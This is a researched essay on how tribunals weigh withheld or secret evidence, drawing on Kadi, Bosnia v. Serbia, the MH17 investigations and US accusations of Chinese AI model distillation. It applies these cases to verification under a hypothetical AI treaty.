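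There is also reason to think that states need less protection than Kadi did. He had lawyers, but no diplomats or intelligence service. A government can have its diplomats ask other countries what the evidence is, and it may have an intelligence service that can find out. It can order searches of its own ministries and companies. Often it already knows what it did, in which case showing it the evidence would mainly help it find the informant.

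An innocent state needs a hearing more than a guilty one does, because it cannot rebut an allegation it cannot see and will find it harder to guess what the allegation is. A government that secretly trained a forbidden AI model at one data centre knows roughly what the inspectors must have found, but a government that did nothing wrong has to work out which of its data centres an analyst misread, and in which month. Few intelligence services could find that out.

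A government can also wrongly believe it is innocent. Kadi said he had not managed his charity's day-to-day work, so he could not have vouched for everything its staff did. Similarly, a company could hide a training run from its government. If the government knew which site was under suspicion, it could investigate and might confirm the charge. An accuser may also need help when the accused state holds the decisive documents, as Serbia did when Bosnia sued it.

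A panel enforcing an AI treaty could apply both European rulings by letting independent judges see the whole file and giving the accused state a gist. If the gist named the site and month of a suspicious training run, an innocent government could respond with its power records and computer logs. If so few people knew about the run that even those details would identify the engineer who reported it, the panel, like British ministers, would have to find other evidence or drop the allegation.

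## Bosnia v. Serbia: redacted documents and dissenting judges

In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the accuser could not see all the evidence. Bosnia sued in 1993, during the Bosnian war, at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. The defendant was Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, and Serbia later replaced it as defendant. Some of the most important documents were records of the Supreme Defence Council, in which Yugoslavia's leaders decided military policy. Bosnia had copies with passages blacked out, and the ICJ never saw the full text.

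Another international court, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which tried individuals, did see the evidence. It obtained the records for its prosecution of Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's wartime president, and its judges let Serbia keep parts of them from the public on grounds of national security. In April 2007 Marlise Simons reported in The New York Times that, according to lawyers involved, Serbian officials had been open about wanting the secrecy to protect Serbia at the ICJ. The tribunal also kept some of its rulings on the records confidential, so outsiders could not easily judge even the reasons for the secrecy. In 2009 it fined its former spokeswoman, Florence Hartmann, for revealing two of those rulings.

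### The request for the full text

In December 2005, two months before the hearings, Bosnia asked the ICJ to make Serbia produce documents. It soon narrowed the request to the redacted passages. The judges declined in February 2006 but reserved the right to request the passages later. During the hearings, Bosnia's deputy agent said that Serbia should not be allowed to answer quotations from the redacted records unless it handed over complete copies. Otherwise, he argued, Serbia would have an "overriding advantage". The judges did not act on this request either.

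The judges gave their reason in the ICJ's judgment, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007). They said Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the ICTY's public files, and had made ample use of it. A British general, Richard Dannatt, had drawn on some of those files when he testified for Bosnia about Belgrade's control over the Bosnian Serbs. The judges added that they had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that they might draw their own conclusions from the redacted text, but they did not say what conclusions, if any, they drew.

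This reasoning is weak. Other evidence, however plentiful, could not replace a record of what Serbia's leaders had told one another in private, just as the American files on Iraq's aluminium tubes could not replace the minutes of Iraq's own committees. Bosnia had asked late, and the ICJ could not have forced Serbia to comply. But if the judges had demanded the unredacted documents and Serbia had refused, the court's statute would have required it to take "formal note" of the refusal.

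### The ruling

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces under General Ratko Mladić killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys from the town of Srebrenica. The ICJ agreed with the ICTY that this was genocide. Elsewhere in Bosnia the ICJ found many atrocities but not the specific intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part, that the legal definition of genocide requires.

By 13 votes to 2, the judges found that Serbia had not committed genocide. The killers were not part of the Serbian state, and Bosnia had not proved that they acted on its instructions or under its effective control. By 11 to 4, the judges found that Serbia had not been complicit, because Bosnia had not proved that Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men when it supplied aid. But they found by 12 to 3 that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide. Its leaders must have been aware of the grave risk, and they did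 not use their influence over the Bosnian Serbs. By 14 to 1, the judges found that Serbia had also broken the Genocide Convention by failing to hand over Mladić.

Serbia did not have to pay compensation, because nobody had shown that its intervention would have saved the victims. Cernic (2007) reports in *Case concerning the application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* that 10,000 people protested in Sarajevo the day after the ruling.

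The ICJ's standard of proof made the missing passages more important. Bosnia had argued for the balance of probabilities, but the ICJ required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia had committed genocide, and applied the same standard to the link between the killers and the state. The gravity of a genocide charge is a good reason to demand such strong proof, but a court that demands it should try harder to obtain the best evidence, particularly when the accused state holds it.

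### Al-Khasawneh's dissent

The ICJ's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh of Jordan, voted that Serbia had both committed genocide and been complicit in it. In his *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* (2007), he wrote that the hidden passages could reasonably be expected to shed light on the central questions of intent and of Serbia's responsibility for the killers' acts. He thought the judges should have demanded the full text, and he called the majority's explanation for not doing so "worse than its failure to act". If Serbia refused, he argued, they should either have made it disprove the allegation or have been readier to draw inferences against it. In a dissent published by the ICJ (2007), Ahmed Mahiou, the judge Bosnia had appointed for the case, also criticised the court's failure to use these powers.

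Al-Khasawneh did not rely on the hidden passages alone. He also cited testimony that anyone can look up and assess, in which the American general Wesley Clark recalled asking Milošević how he could have let Mladić kill all those people at Srebrenica. By Clark's account, Milošević replied that he had warned Mladić not to do it, but Mladić had not listened. If Clark remembered correctly, this suggests that Milošević knew beforehand what Mladić might do, but also that he did not control him. Al-Khasawneh also noted that Mladić and Milošević had met the European negotiator Carl Bildt together while the killings were being planned. He conceded that such facts might prove little individually, but thought that together they showed Belgrade was fully aware of the decisions about Srebrenica.

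### What a refusal proves

An adverse inference treats a party's refusal to produce evidence as a sign that the evidence would hurt its case. Al-Khasawneh supported his argument with the ICJ's first case, about two British destroyers that struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946. IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016) records that the explosions caused serious loss of life. Britain could not prove directly that Albania had known of the mines. The judges said in 1949 that a state with exclusive control of its territory may hold all the direct proof, so its victim should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". They inferred that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and found Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

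In the same case, Britain did refuse to produce naval orders, known as XCU, that the judges had asked for, citing naval secrecy. A British naval document submitted to the judges referred to these orders and mentioned that the ships had taken the chance to study Albania's defences. If the orders had told the crews to spy, Albania could have argued that the voyage was not the innocent passage that international law protects. In their judgment (ICJ, 1949), the judges decided that they could draw no conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the actual events showed, and they held that the October voyage had been lawful.

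The precedent therefore helps Al-Khasawneh less than he implied. It supports inferences against a party that controls the evidence, but the judges drew none in the one instance where a party had refused to hand over a document. Serbia also did not control Srebrenica as Albania controlled its coast. But Serbia did have exclusive control of its unredacted records, apart from the copies at the ICTY, and Bosnia had no other way to get them.

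How much a refusal should count depends on how often a government with nothing to hide would also refuse. Suppose a government would withhold incriminating minutes 95% of the time. If it would also withhold harmless ones 60% of the time, because armies classify nearly everything, a refusal multiplies the odds that the minutes are incriminating by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. Someone who had put the chance at 20% should raise it only to 28%. If the government would withhold harmless minutes just 10% of the time, a refusal multiplies the odds by 9.5, and the same person should raise the chance to 70%.

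If a court offers to read secret documents in private, a government's refusal to share them is more informative, because an innocent government has less reason to refuse. Serbia had already let the ICTY's judges read the records, so it would have had trouble explaining why the ICJ's judges could not.

Even a strong inference from Serbia's refusal to disclose the redacted passages would not have established what they contained. Serbia had a motive to hide anything that would help Bosnia, including evidence that it paid the Bosnian Serb army and supplied it with ammunition. Such evidence would be damaging without proving that Belgrade knew of a plan to commit genocide, so a judge who treated the refusal as proof of the genocide charge would be guessing.

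An accused state may also have secret evidence that would clear it. In January 1985 the United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case at the ICJ over American support for rebels there. It said that much of its evidence of Nicaraguan aggression was sensitive intelligence, which it would not present in public or to a court with two judges from the Soviet bloc. The ICJ ruled against the United States the following year. Outsiders could not tell how much of the American explanation was true, and a rule that automatically drew an adverse inference from withheld evidence would have applied whether or not it was.

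### What the records later showed

IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* quotes Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softić, as saying the judges had told his team that they already had enough evidence. Parts of the records soon appeared elsewhere. Balkan Witness, a website that collects writing on the Yugoslav wars, lists a November 2007 article by Edina Bećirević about excerpts in a book from Montenegro. She thought the excerpts suggested that the ruling might be wrong. Another article on the list claimed that the documents confirmed Belgrade's direct control of the Bosnian Serb army and government, which was a central issue in the case.

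The ICTY's trial of General Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of staff of the Yugoslav army, made the fullest public use of the records. In 2011 the trial judges relied on them to describe how the Supreme Defence Council had approved weapons, ammunition and officers' pay for the Bosnian Serb army. They convicted Perišić of aiding murder and other crimes, with one judge dissenting. Prosecutors had not charged him with genocide. The appeal judges acquitted him in 2013, again with one dissent, because they thought he had not specifically directed the aid towards crimes.

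These disclosures strengthened the evidence that Belgrade had sustained the Bosnian Serb army, but the ICJ had already accepted in 2007 that Serbia gave the army considerable military and financial support. The records used in the Perišić trial did not establish that Serbia's leaders ordered the killings at Srebrenica or knew of the decision when it was made. On that evidence, full disclosure would probably not have changed the 13–2 finding. It was more likely to have changed the finding on complicity, although four more judges would have had to dissent.

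The ICJ never considered the matter again. Its statute gives a party ten years to request a revision based on new facts. Softić filed a request in February 2017, shortly before the deadline, but Bosnia's three-member presidency had not authorised it and the ICJ took no action.

Serbia slowly and incompletely accepted the parts of the ruling that went against it. In March 2010 its parliament condemned the crime at Srebrenica as the ICJ had established it, though without using the word genocide. In 2011 Serbia arrested Mladić and sent him to The Hague. It wanted to join the European Union, which had made cooperation with the ICTY a condition, so this is weak evidence that the ruling persuaded anyone.

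### What a vote count tells outsiders

The ICJ published each judge's vote on each question. Some courts, such as the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled for Kadi, issue a single judgment without votes or dissents. The difference matters to someone who cannot see the evidence and must judge a finding by the people who made it.

If five judges vote independently, and each votes "breach" with probability 0.8 when there was a breach and 0.2 when there was not, then each vote for breach multiplies the odds that there was a breach by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Each vote against divides them by 4. A unanimous finding multiplies the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024. In a 4–1 decision, the dissent cancels one vote for breach, which leaves a factor of 4³ = 64. A 3–2 decision leaves a factor of 4, the same as a single judge's vote for breach.

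If the panel announces only that a majority found a breach, an outsider has to average over the possible vote splits. At least three of the five judges would vote for breach 94.2% of the time if there was one and 5.8% of the time if there was not, so the announcement multiplies the odds of a breach by about 16. The outsider would believe a 3–2 finding far too readily and a unanimous one not readily enough. In this model, 88% of mistaken findings of breach would be 3–2 decisions, compared with 22% of correct ones.

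The large numbers depend on the judges making their mistakes independently. A single forged document or lying informant can mislead all the judges who read the same secret file. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the file supports the wrong conclusion, and that each judge follows the file 87.5% of the time, whether or not it is right. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but their errors now tend to coincide. The table shows how the belief of someone who began with a 20% suspicion changes.

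| What the panel publishes | Independent judges: odds multiply by | 20% becomes | Judges sharing one file: odds multiply by | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A majority found a breach" | 16 | 80% | 7.9 | 66% |
| 5–0 | 1,024 | 99.6% | 9.0 | 69% |
| 4–1 | 64 | 94% | 8.8 | 69% |
| 3–2 | 4 | 50% | 4 | 50% |

When judges share a file, the factor can never exceed 9, however many of them agree, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the evidence they all read is misleading. Requiring four votes for a finding would cut the false-alarm rate from 5.8% to 0.7% if the judges were independent, but would miss about a quarter of real breaches. With a shared file, it would cut the rate only from about 11% to 9%, for the same reason. A panel worried about another Curveball would do better to look for a separate source of evidence than to add judges.

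Complete agreement can even be a sign that the process is flawed. Lachlan Gunn and colleagues showed in *Too good to be true* (2016) that if a police line-up has a small chance of being biased, further unanimous identifications eventually make the suspect's guilt less likely. Witnesses make mistakes, so when none of them disagrees, the line-up may be biased.

The simple model fits the votes in the Bosnian case badly. Mahiou voted for Bosnia on every main question about genocide, and Serbia's appointee, Milenko Kreća, voted for Serbia. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in 2005 that ICJ judges voted for their own states about 90% of the time. A vote that a judge would have cast whatever the evidence should not persuade anyone. Without the two appointees, the judges divided 12–1 on whether Serbia had committed genocide, 10–3 on complicity and 11–2 on the duty to prevent genocide. The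 complicity vote should leave an outsider most doubtful, because Judges Keith and Bennouna, who rejected the main charge, joined Al-Khasawneh in finding Serbia complicit.

The judges were also deciding questions of law. Five of them thought that the ICJ had no jurisdiction over the case, and much of Al-Khasawneh's dispute with the majority concerned how closely a state must control a foreign army before it becomes responsible for that army's crimes. Agreement about a legal test does not make secret evidence more reliable, so a panel should publish separate votes on the facts and on the law.

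### Does dissent weaken a finding?

Research on American courts is mixed on whether dissent reduces public support. James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott reported in *Courting the Public* (2009) that participants in an experiment were more willing to agree with and accept a Supreme Court decision when it was unanimous, even if they were inclined to disagree with it. Michael Salamone studied press coverage and public reactions for *Perceptions of a Polarized Court* (2018) and argued that dissent can help a court win support, because open disagreement appeals to people's democratic values.

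For a breach finding, governments' reactions matter more. In *The Dilemma of Dissent* (2020), Daniel Naurin and Øyvind Stiansen found that states complied less with international human rights courts' judgments when the judges were split. Dissent may not be the only cause. A case that divides the judges may concern an unclear rule or a burdensome remedy, and a government might resist the judgment even if the judges had hidden their disagreement.

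Unanimity is not enough to secure compliance. In 2016 five arbitrators unanimously rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China refused to accept the award. Governments determined to reject a ruling can find excuses other than a dissent, so a published dissent probably matters most to undecided third states.

A body that hides a 3–2 split may gain acceptance, but only by making the finding look stronger than it is. It would also lose the benefit of unanimity, because outsiders could not tell its unanimous findings from close ones. Readers can learn more from a reasoned dissent than from the vote count. If one member of a panel writes that the case depends on an informant whom nobody has questioned, they learn that the file may be misleading. The American public lacked this kind of help in 2002, when officials did not say which agencies doubted the claim about the tubes.

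The best argument for hiding votes is that it protects the judges. *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017), by Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack, explains that a judge may be afraid to vote against governments that can see her vote and decide whether to reappoint her. An anonymous tally would protect her and still show whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2, but outsiders could not then discount the votes of judges like Mahiou and Kreća. If judges served long terms and could not be reappointed, a panel could publish the names as well.

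## Flight MH17: a finding built on evidence the public could check

Bosnia had no substitute for the passages that Serbia withheld. The investigators of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 also worked without the most sensitive evidence in their case, but they found enough elsewhere. The airliner was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur on 17 July 2014 when it crashed in eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army in the area. American officials said within days that they had detected a missile launch, but they never published the data. A Dutch court convicted three men of murder in 2022, and two international bodies found Russia responsible in 2025.

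### The American detection

On 20 July, Secretary of State John Kerry said on television that "we picked up the imagery of this launch" and that the Americans knew the missile's trajectory. Parry (2016), an American journalist who doubted the official account, complained that the data had never been released. Russia blamed a Ukrainian military aircraft, and The Moscow Times' *Dutch MH17 Crash Investigators Want Access to Russian Intelligence Reports* (2014) noted that the American and Russian governments were both citing intelligence nobody else could see.

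The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, later gave the Dutch a short written statement. The office wrote that the agencies had detected the launch of an SA-11, the Western name for a Buk anti-aircraft missile, about six kilometres south of the town of Snizhne when MH17 lost contact. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data*, the United States keeps secret how its launch-detection system works. The prosecutors later stressed that the statement described a detection rather than a picture. Such systems can work by sensing heat, so the "imagery" that critics demanded for years may never have included anything like a photograph.

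The Americans let one Dutch prosecutor, who handled intelligence matters, check the statement. He attended a briefing and read classified documents, though not all the underlying data, and reported that the documents supported the statement. The only outsider who saw the file therefore worked for the prosecution, the opposite of the British system of special advocates.

Four men were accused of helping to bring down the aircraft. One of them, Oleg Pulatov, was represented at the trial by lawyers, who asked to question the statement's author. In July 2020 the judges ordered a new request to the United States for the data. The investigating judge offered to accept conditions on its use, according to the District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day, 7 June 2021* (2021), but the United States refused, citing its duty to protect "intelligence sources and methods".

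In *MH-17 Trial*, Wolffenbuttel (2021) argued that foreign intelligence should serve only as a lead to other evidence if the defence cannot test it. He had once been an apprentice at the firm defending Pulatov, but his position matched the rules of the ICTY, the tribunal that tried Milošević. Two months later the prosecutors conceded much of the point, saying that the American statement had "limited probative value" and that they would not use it as evidence (Dutch Public Prosecution Service, *Court session 24 June 2021*, 2021).

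The American information may still have helped investigators as a lead. In February 2016 the chief prosecutor, Fred Westerbeke, said his team would combine it with phone taps and witness statements to find the launch site, according to DutchNews.nl (2016).

### Phones, cameras and wreckage

In October 2015 the Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents, could only narrow the launch site to an area of about 320 square kilometres. Eleven months later a Joint Investigation Team from Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine traced the launch to a single field near the village of Pervomaiskyi, which separatists controlled at the time of the launch. Scoop's *JIT* reproduces the announcement.

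Much of the evidence for this came from bystanders. Photographs and videos from 17 July show a Buk launcher passing through Donetsk and several other towns towards Snizhne on a Volvo truck with a white cab. One video shows the launcher carrying four missiles, and another, filmed in Luhansk early the next morning, shows it with one missing. Volunteers at Bellingcat, an online investigative group founded days before the crash, worked out each location by matching buildings and trees in the images to maps and satellite photographs. Anyone with a computer could repeat the work. Bellingcat also matched marks on the launcher to those on one filmed in a Russian military convoy that June, and traced it to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. The Joint Investigation Team reached the same conclusion in 2018.

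Outsiders also tested Russia's satellite images. In 2016 arms control researchers in California reported that images the Russian defence ministry had presented four days after the crash had been altered. When Dutch prosecutors asked for the original files, Russia sent low-resolution copies, and in 2020 it said it had not kept the imagery of the site it blamed.

The District Court of The Hague gave great weight to photographs of the missile's smoke trail (*Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing*, 2022). A resident of Torez took some from his balcony. Dutch forensic scientists examined his camera and memory card and found no tampering, and the national weather institute verified the time. An unknown photographer took others in Snizhne. Each set gives only the direction from the camera to the trail, but the two lines cross slightly west of Pervomaiskyi.

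Commercial satellites took no usable picture of the field on the day of the shootdown, but a dark triangular patch appeared in one corner between 16 and 20 July, with vehicle tracks more than three metres wide leading to it. A journalist who filmed the patch on 22 July reported traces of fire.

Investigators identified the weapon as a Buk missile from fragments recovered after the crash. Pathologists found a 5.7-gram piece of steel, shaped like part of a bow tie, in the body of a crew member. One type of Buk warhead contains bow-tie-shaped pieces weighing 8.1 grams. Pulatov's lawyers argued that the fragment was too light, but when investigators detonated such a warhead, some of the pieces weighed only 2.5 grams afterwards. Two other parts of a Buk missile had lodged in the aircraft's frame and in the groove of a cockpit window.

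### The parts that stayed secret

Not all of this evidence was open. The judges kept secret the identity of an important eyewitness, known as M58, who had served with the separatists. He said he heard a tracked vehicle, saw a missile rise in a zigzag, and then saw a Buk launcher with one missile missing. He also described the fighters' joy at hitting what they took for a military aircraft, and their horror when they learned it was a passenger plane.

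Pulatov's lawyers questioned M58 for several days, with some limits to protect him, whereas American officials had never questioned Curveball, the informant behind the story of Iraq's mobile weapons factories. The lawyers found inconsistencies in M58's times and distances, which the judges attributed to memory. Investigators had checked his account of his service against facts that were not public, so he could not have copied it from the news. The judges found him reliable, and his story agreed with the photographs.

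The intercepted calls presented a different problem, because much of the prosecution's material came from Ukraine's security service, which had an obvious interest in the result. In the calls, separatists discuss a Buk on its way to Pervomaiskyi. Phone mast records showed their phones moving along the route where bystanders had filmed the launcher. Pulatov received more than 900 further recordings in July 2020. Almost a year later, prosecutors said, he had not identified any call he thought was doctored.

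### The judgment of November 2022

On 17 November 2022 the judges convicted Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko in their absence and sentenced them to life imprisonment. They acquitted Pulatov because they could not show that he had contributed enough to the launcher's use. Just Security's *Dutch Court in Life Sentences Russia Had Overall Control of Forces* explains that the judgment became final because none of the convicted men appealed. Dutch courts keep their deliberations secret, so outsiders do not know whether the three judges agreed.

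The American statement is not among the evidence they said they relied on. They thought each main type of evidence was strong by itself and that together they left no reasonable doubt. They also thought it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so much material of such different types so quickly without leaving a trace.

The judges applied the same standard to evidence that favoured Russia. Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, had calculated that the missile came from near another village, Zaroshchenske. Its expert answered questions for seven days but would not explain his data and methods clearly enough for others to check, so the judges gave the calculation no weight. They said the company's conclusions could have counted, despite its state ownership, if other experts had been able to reproduce them.

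Publicity also caused problems. In May 2022, during the trial, the prosecutors put documents from the case file online without the defence's objections to them. The judges called this a "blatant disregard" of their ruling on who could receive such information, but decided that it had not influenced them and that the trial had been fair. Still, a body that wants the public to check its evidence should probably wait until the accused has had a chance to reply, and publish the evidence and the reply together.

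The defence had a stronger complaint about the handling of other explanations. In November 2020 the judges refused its request for more time to investigate whether a Ukrainian jet or a Ukrainian Buk had brought down the aircraft. Meduza's *Dutch court refuses to consider alternative explanations for MH17 crash* (2020) reports that the judges thought the defence had not described any clear alternative. By the end of the trial, the defence had suggested that a Ukrainian crew was aiming at an Air India flight. The judges examined this explanation and found that the Air India plane had been far out of range.

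The judges also found that Russia had exercised overall control over the separatists from mid-May 2014. This could have helped the accused, since soldiers in a war between states may have immunity for attacks on military targets. But Russia denied any connection with the separatists, so the judges did not treat the accused as part of Russia's armed forces.

### The two findings against Russia

A Dutch criminal court cannot rule on another state's liability. Australia and the Netherlands had therefore complained in March 2022 to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. ICAO's Council of 36 governments can decide disputes under the main aviation treaty, and on 12 May 2025 it found that Russia had broken the treaty's Article 3 bis, which forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO announced that the claims were "well founded in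 fact and in law" and said the detailed reasons would follow. The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) refers to a "large majority" and the UK Government's *MH17* to a "clear majority". Neither phrase shows whether governments friendly to Russia voted for the finding.

The European Court of Human Rights followed on 9 July. It held Russia responsible for the deaths and for adding to the relatives' suffering by denying its involvement and obstructing the investigations, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025). The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that the judges unanimously found that Russia had effective control over the separatist territories, so they did not have to decide whether Russian soldiers or separatists had fired the missile. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ had asked whether Serbia controlled the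 particular operation, so gaps in the evidence about who gave orders weakened Bosnia's claim much more.

### Russia's objections and appeal

Russia stopped taking part in the ICAO case in 2024. Коммерсантъ's *МИД России* reports that Russia said the organisation had refused to investigate independently and that most Council members were biased. Russia had left the European court's jurisdiction in 2022, and the Kremlin called that court's judgment void.

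Some of Russia's objections are reasonable. TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation* quotes the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, who said that the Council's members represent governments and are not independent judges. This is true, and a good reason to treat their vote as weaker evidence than the Dutch judgment. In September 2025 the ministry had also complained that the Council relied on a Dutch inquiry whose evidence came mostly from Ukraine. ICAO describes written submissions and oral hearings, which are a normal way to decide a dispute but not a new investigation, so the Council could easily have repeated any mistake the Dutch inquiry made.

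The objections about the crash itself are weaker. Zakharova said that Ukraine had failed to close its airspace completely, which may make Ukraine partly to blame for the deaths but has no bearing on who fired the missile. She also cited markings on missile debris that Russia says prove the missile came from Ukraine. However, the Hague judges based their finding about the weapon on fragments embedded in bodies and in the aircraft, not on debris found on the ground.

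Коммерсантъ also reported that in 2024 the International Court of Justice had rejected claims of Russian involvement. But the court had held that a treaty against financing terrorism did not cover supplying weapons, so it did not decide who had shot down the aircraft.

Russia appealed to the ICJ against the ICAO decision in September 2025 and filed its written case in June 2026. According to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), Zakharova said on 5 November that Russia was relying on nine grounds and that the appeal had frozen the Council's decision. The aviation treaty does suspend most Council decisions during an appeal. The appeal gives the ICJ a chance to examine the case with Russia taking part.

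### Who was persuaded

The Russian government still denies responsibility, but its story has changed. In 2014 it blamed a Ukrainian aircraft, and now it says a Ukrainian Buk fired the missile. The fragments and photographs may have made the first account too hard to defend. If so, public evidence narrowed the dispute to whose launcher was used.

Most Russians had made up their minds before any investigator reported. In a Levada Center poll taken days after the crash, more than 80% blamed Ukraine's forces and about 3% blamed the separatists. The poll shows how hard it would be to change their minds, but it was taken too early to measure how many people the later evidence persuaded. Since 2022 Russians have risked prosecution for spreading what the state calls false information about its army, so a new poll would be hard to interpret.

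Other governments were more receptive, though their votes are an imperfect guide to what they believed. In July 2015 eleven of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted to set up an international tribunal for the case. China, Angola and Venezuela abstained, and Russia vetoed the proposal. A member could have supported a tribunal because it was still unsure who was guilty. In June 2019, before the judges had heard the evidence in public, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, dismissed the charges against the four men as hearsay, although his country belonged to the investigation team.

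The ICAO vote is the best sign that the finding later won wide acceptance, since members had to say whether Russia had broken the rule. The praise in the French Foreign Ministry's *ICAO Council vote on the downing of flight MH17* (2025) is weaker evidence, because France is a Dutch ally. In September 2025 Russia also fell six votes short of winning a seat on the Council, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia loses bid to secure seat on UN aviation authority council* (2025), but Russia's opponents had also campaigned over uncertified aircraft and interference with satellite navigation.

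### What the satellite data would have added

The American data would have been most useful at the beginning. Suppose that in July 2014 an outsider saw a 20% chance that the missile came from separatist territory. Remembering Iraq, he thought the United States would make this accusation 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The American claim should then have raised his estimate to 43%. If the smoke-trail photographs, the footage of the launcher and M58's testimony were independent, and each multiplied the odds by ten, they alone would have raised his estimate from 20% to 99.6%. Adding the American claim would then have raised it only to 99.9%.

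Publishing the time and place of the launch with supporting data might have helped investigators identify the launch field in less than the two years it took them. Russia could have called the data a forgery, but other states could have compared it with the bystanders' photographs.

The satellite data would probably not have filled the largest gap in the case. The Hague judges could not establish what the launcher's crew had done, who ordered the shot or why, and a system that detects launches cannot show any of this. When the Joint Investigation Team suspended its work in February 2023, it said there were strong indications that President Putin had approved supplying the missile system, but not enough evidence to prosecute him. Any secret evidence that could settle these questions is more likely to be intercepted Russian orders than satellite data.

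### Could investigators of an AI breach do the same?

A Buk launcher has to travel by road, where people can film it, but a forbidden AI model can be trained inside an ordinary building. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. If one modern chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a thousand chips would reach the limit in 29 days. They would need less than two megawatts, so a passer-by wouldn't notice anything.

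A run a thousand times larger would be harder to hide. Even with 100,000 chips, it would take more than nine months and use roughly 140 megawatts. Outsiders could find the site in commercial satellite photographs and estimate its power supply, and journalists could look for shipping records and former employees. But they couldn't tell from this evidence whether the site was being used for a forbidden training run or for the permitted use of existing models, since both need the same buildings and chips. Public evidence could refute a government's denial that it had such a site, but a panel would usually still need logs, weights or a witness to show what the chips were computing.

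The treatment of M58 shows one way to use a witness's testimony without publishing his name. He could answer detailed questions and remain anonymous because many fighters could have stood near that field. The same approach might not protect an engineer who was one of six people with access to a secret model, since a single precise answer could identify her.

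## US accusations that Chinese firms copied American AI models

No treaty forbids distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models "at an industrial scale". They alleged that the companies had broken the American developers' terms of use and evaded the limits on who may have an account. No court or panel ruled on the charge. The case therefore shows how people respond to an accusation about AI that rests on undisclosed evidence, but not how they would respond to a treaty body's ruling.

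Even the word "theft" is doubtful. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* cites legal specialists who say a model's output is unlikely to count as intellectual property in the way a book does. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that American trade-secret law does not seem to cover mass distillation, because the distiller receives the same kind of output as a legitimate user. Breach of contract is a simpler charge. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, bars Chinese companies from using them, and some developers bar customers from training competing models on the output they receive.

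### From company complaints to a joint advisory

Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected with the Chinese developer DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. When DeepSeek's R1 model caused a sensation in January 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. EPIC's *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee* acknowledged that he might be right but warned that everyone involved had an incentive to call DeepSeek's success a violation, whether or not it was one.

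In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000, or 1%, to DeepSeek. It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms, but it did not publish the underlying records.

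The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, issued a memo accusing entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House did not reply when the trade magazine Security Management asked for more details. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

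On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the fullest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The NSA gathers electronic intelligence, and CISA helps American organisations defend their computers. Their advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. It said the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) since at least late 2024, and listed the American models each had used. That month Anthropic raised its count to nearly 200 million exchanges, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

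### What anyone can check

Readers without access to the secret evidence can still find mistakes in the parts of the advisory that concern public facts. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the American models came out after that. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the charge could still be true of the later versions. The dates are wrong even so, because the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025.

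The list for Moonshot has a different problem because it includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 for anyone to download. Moonshot would not have needed a false account to learn from that model, and developers widely accept distillation of open models.

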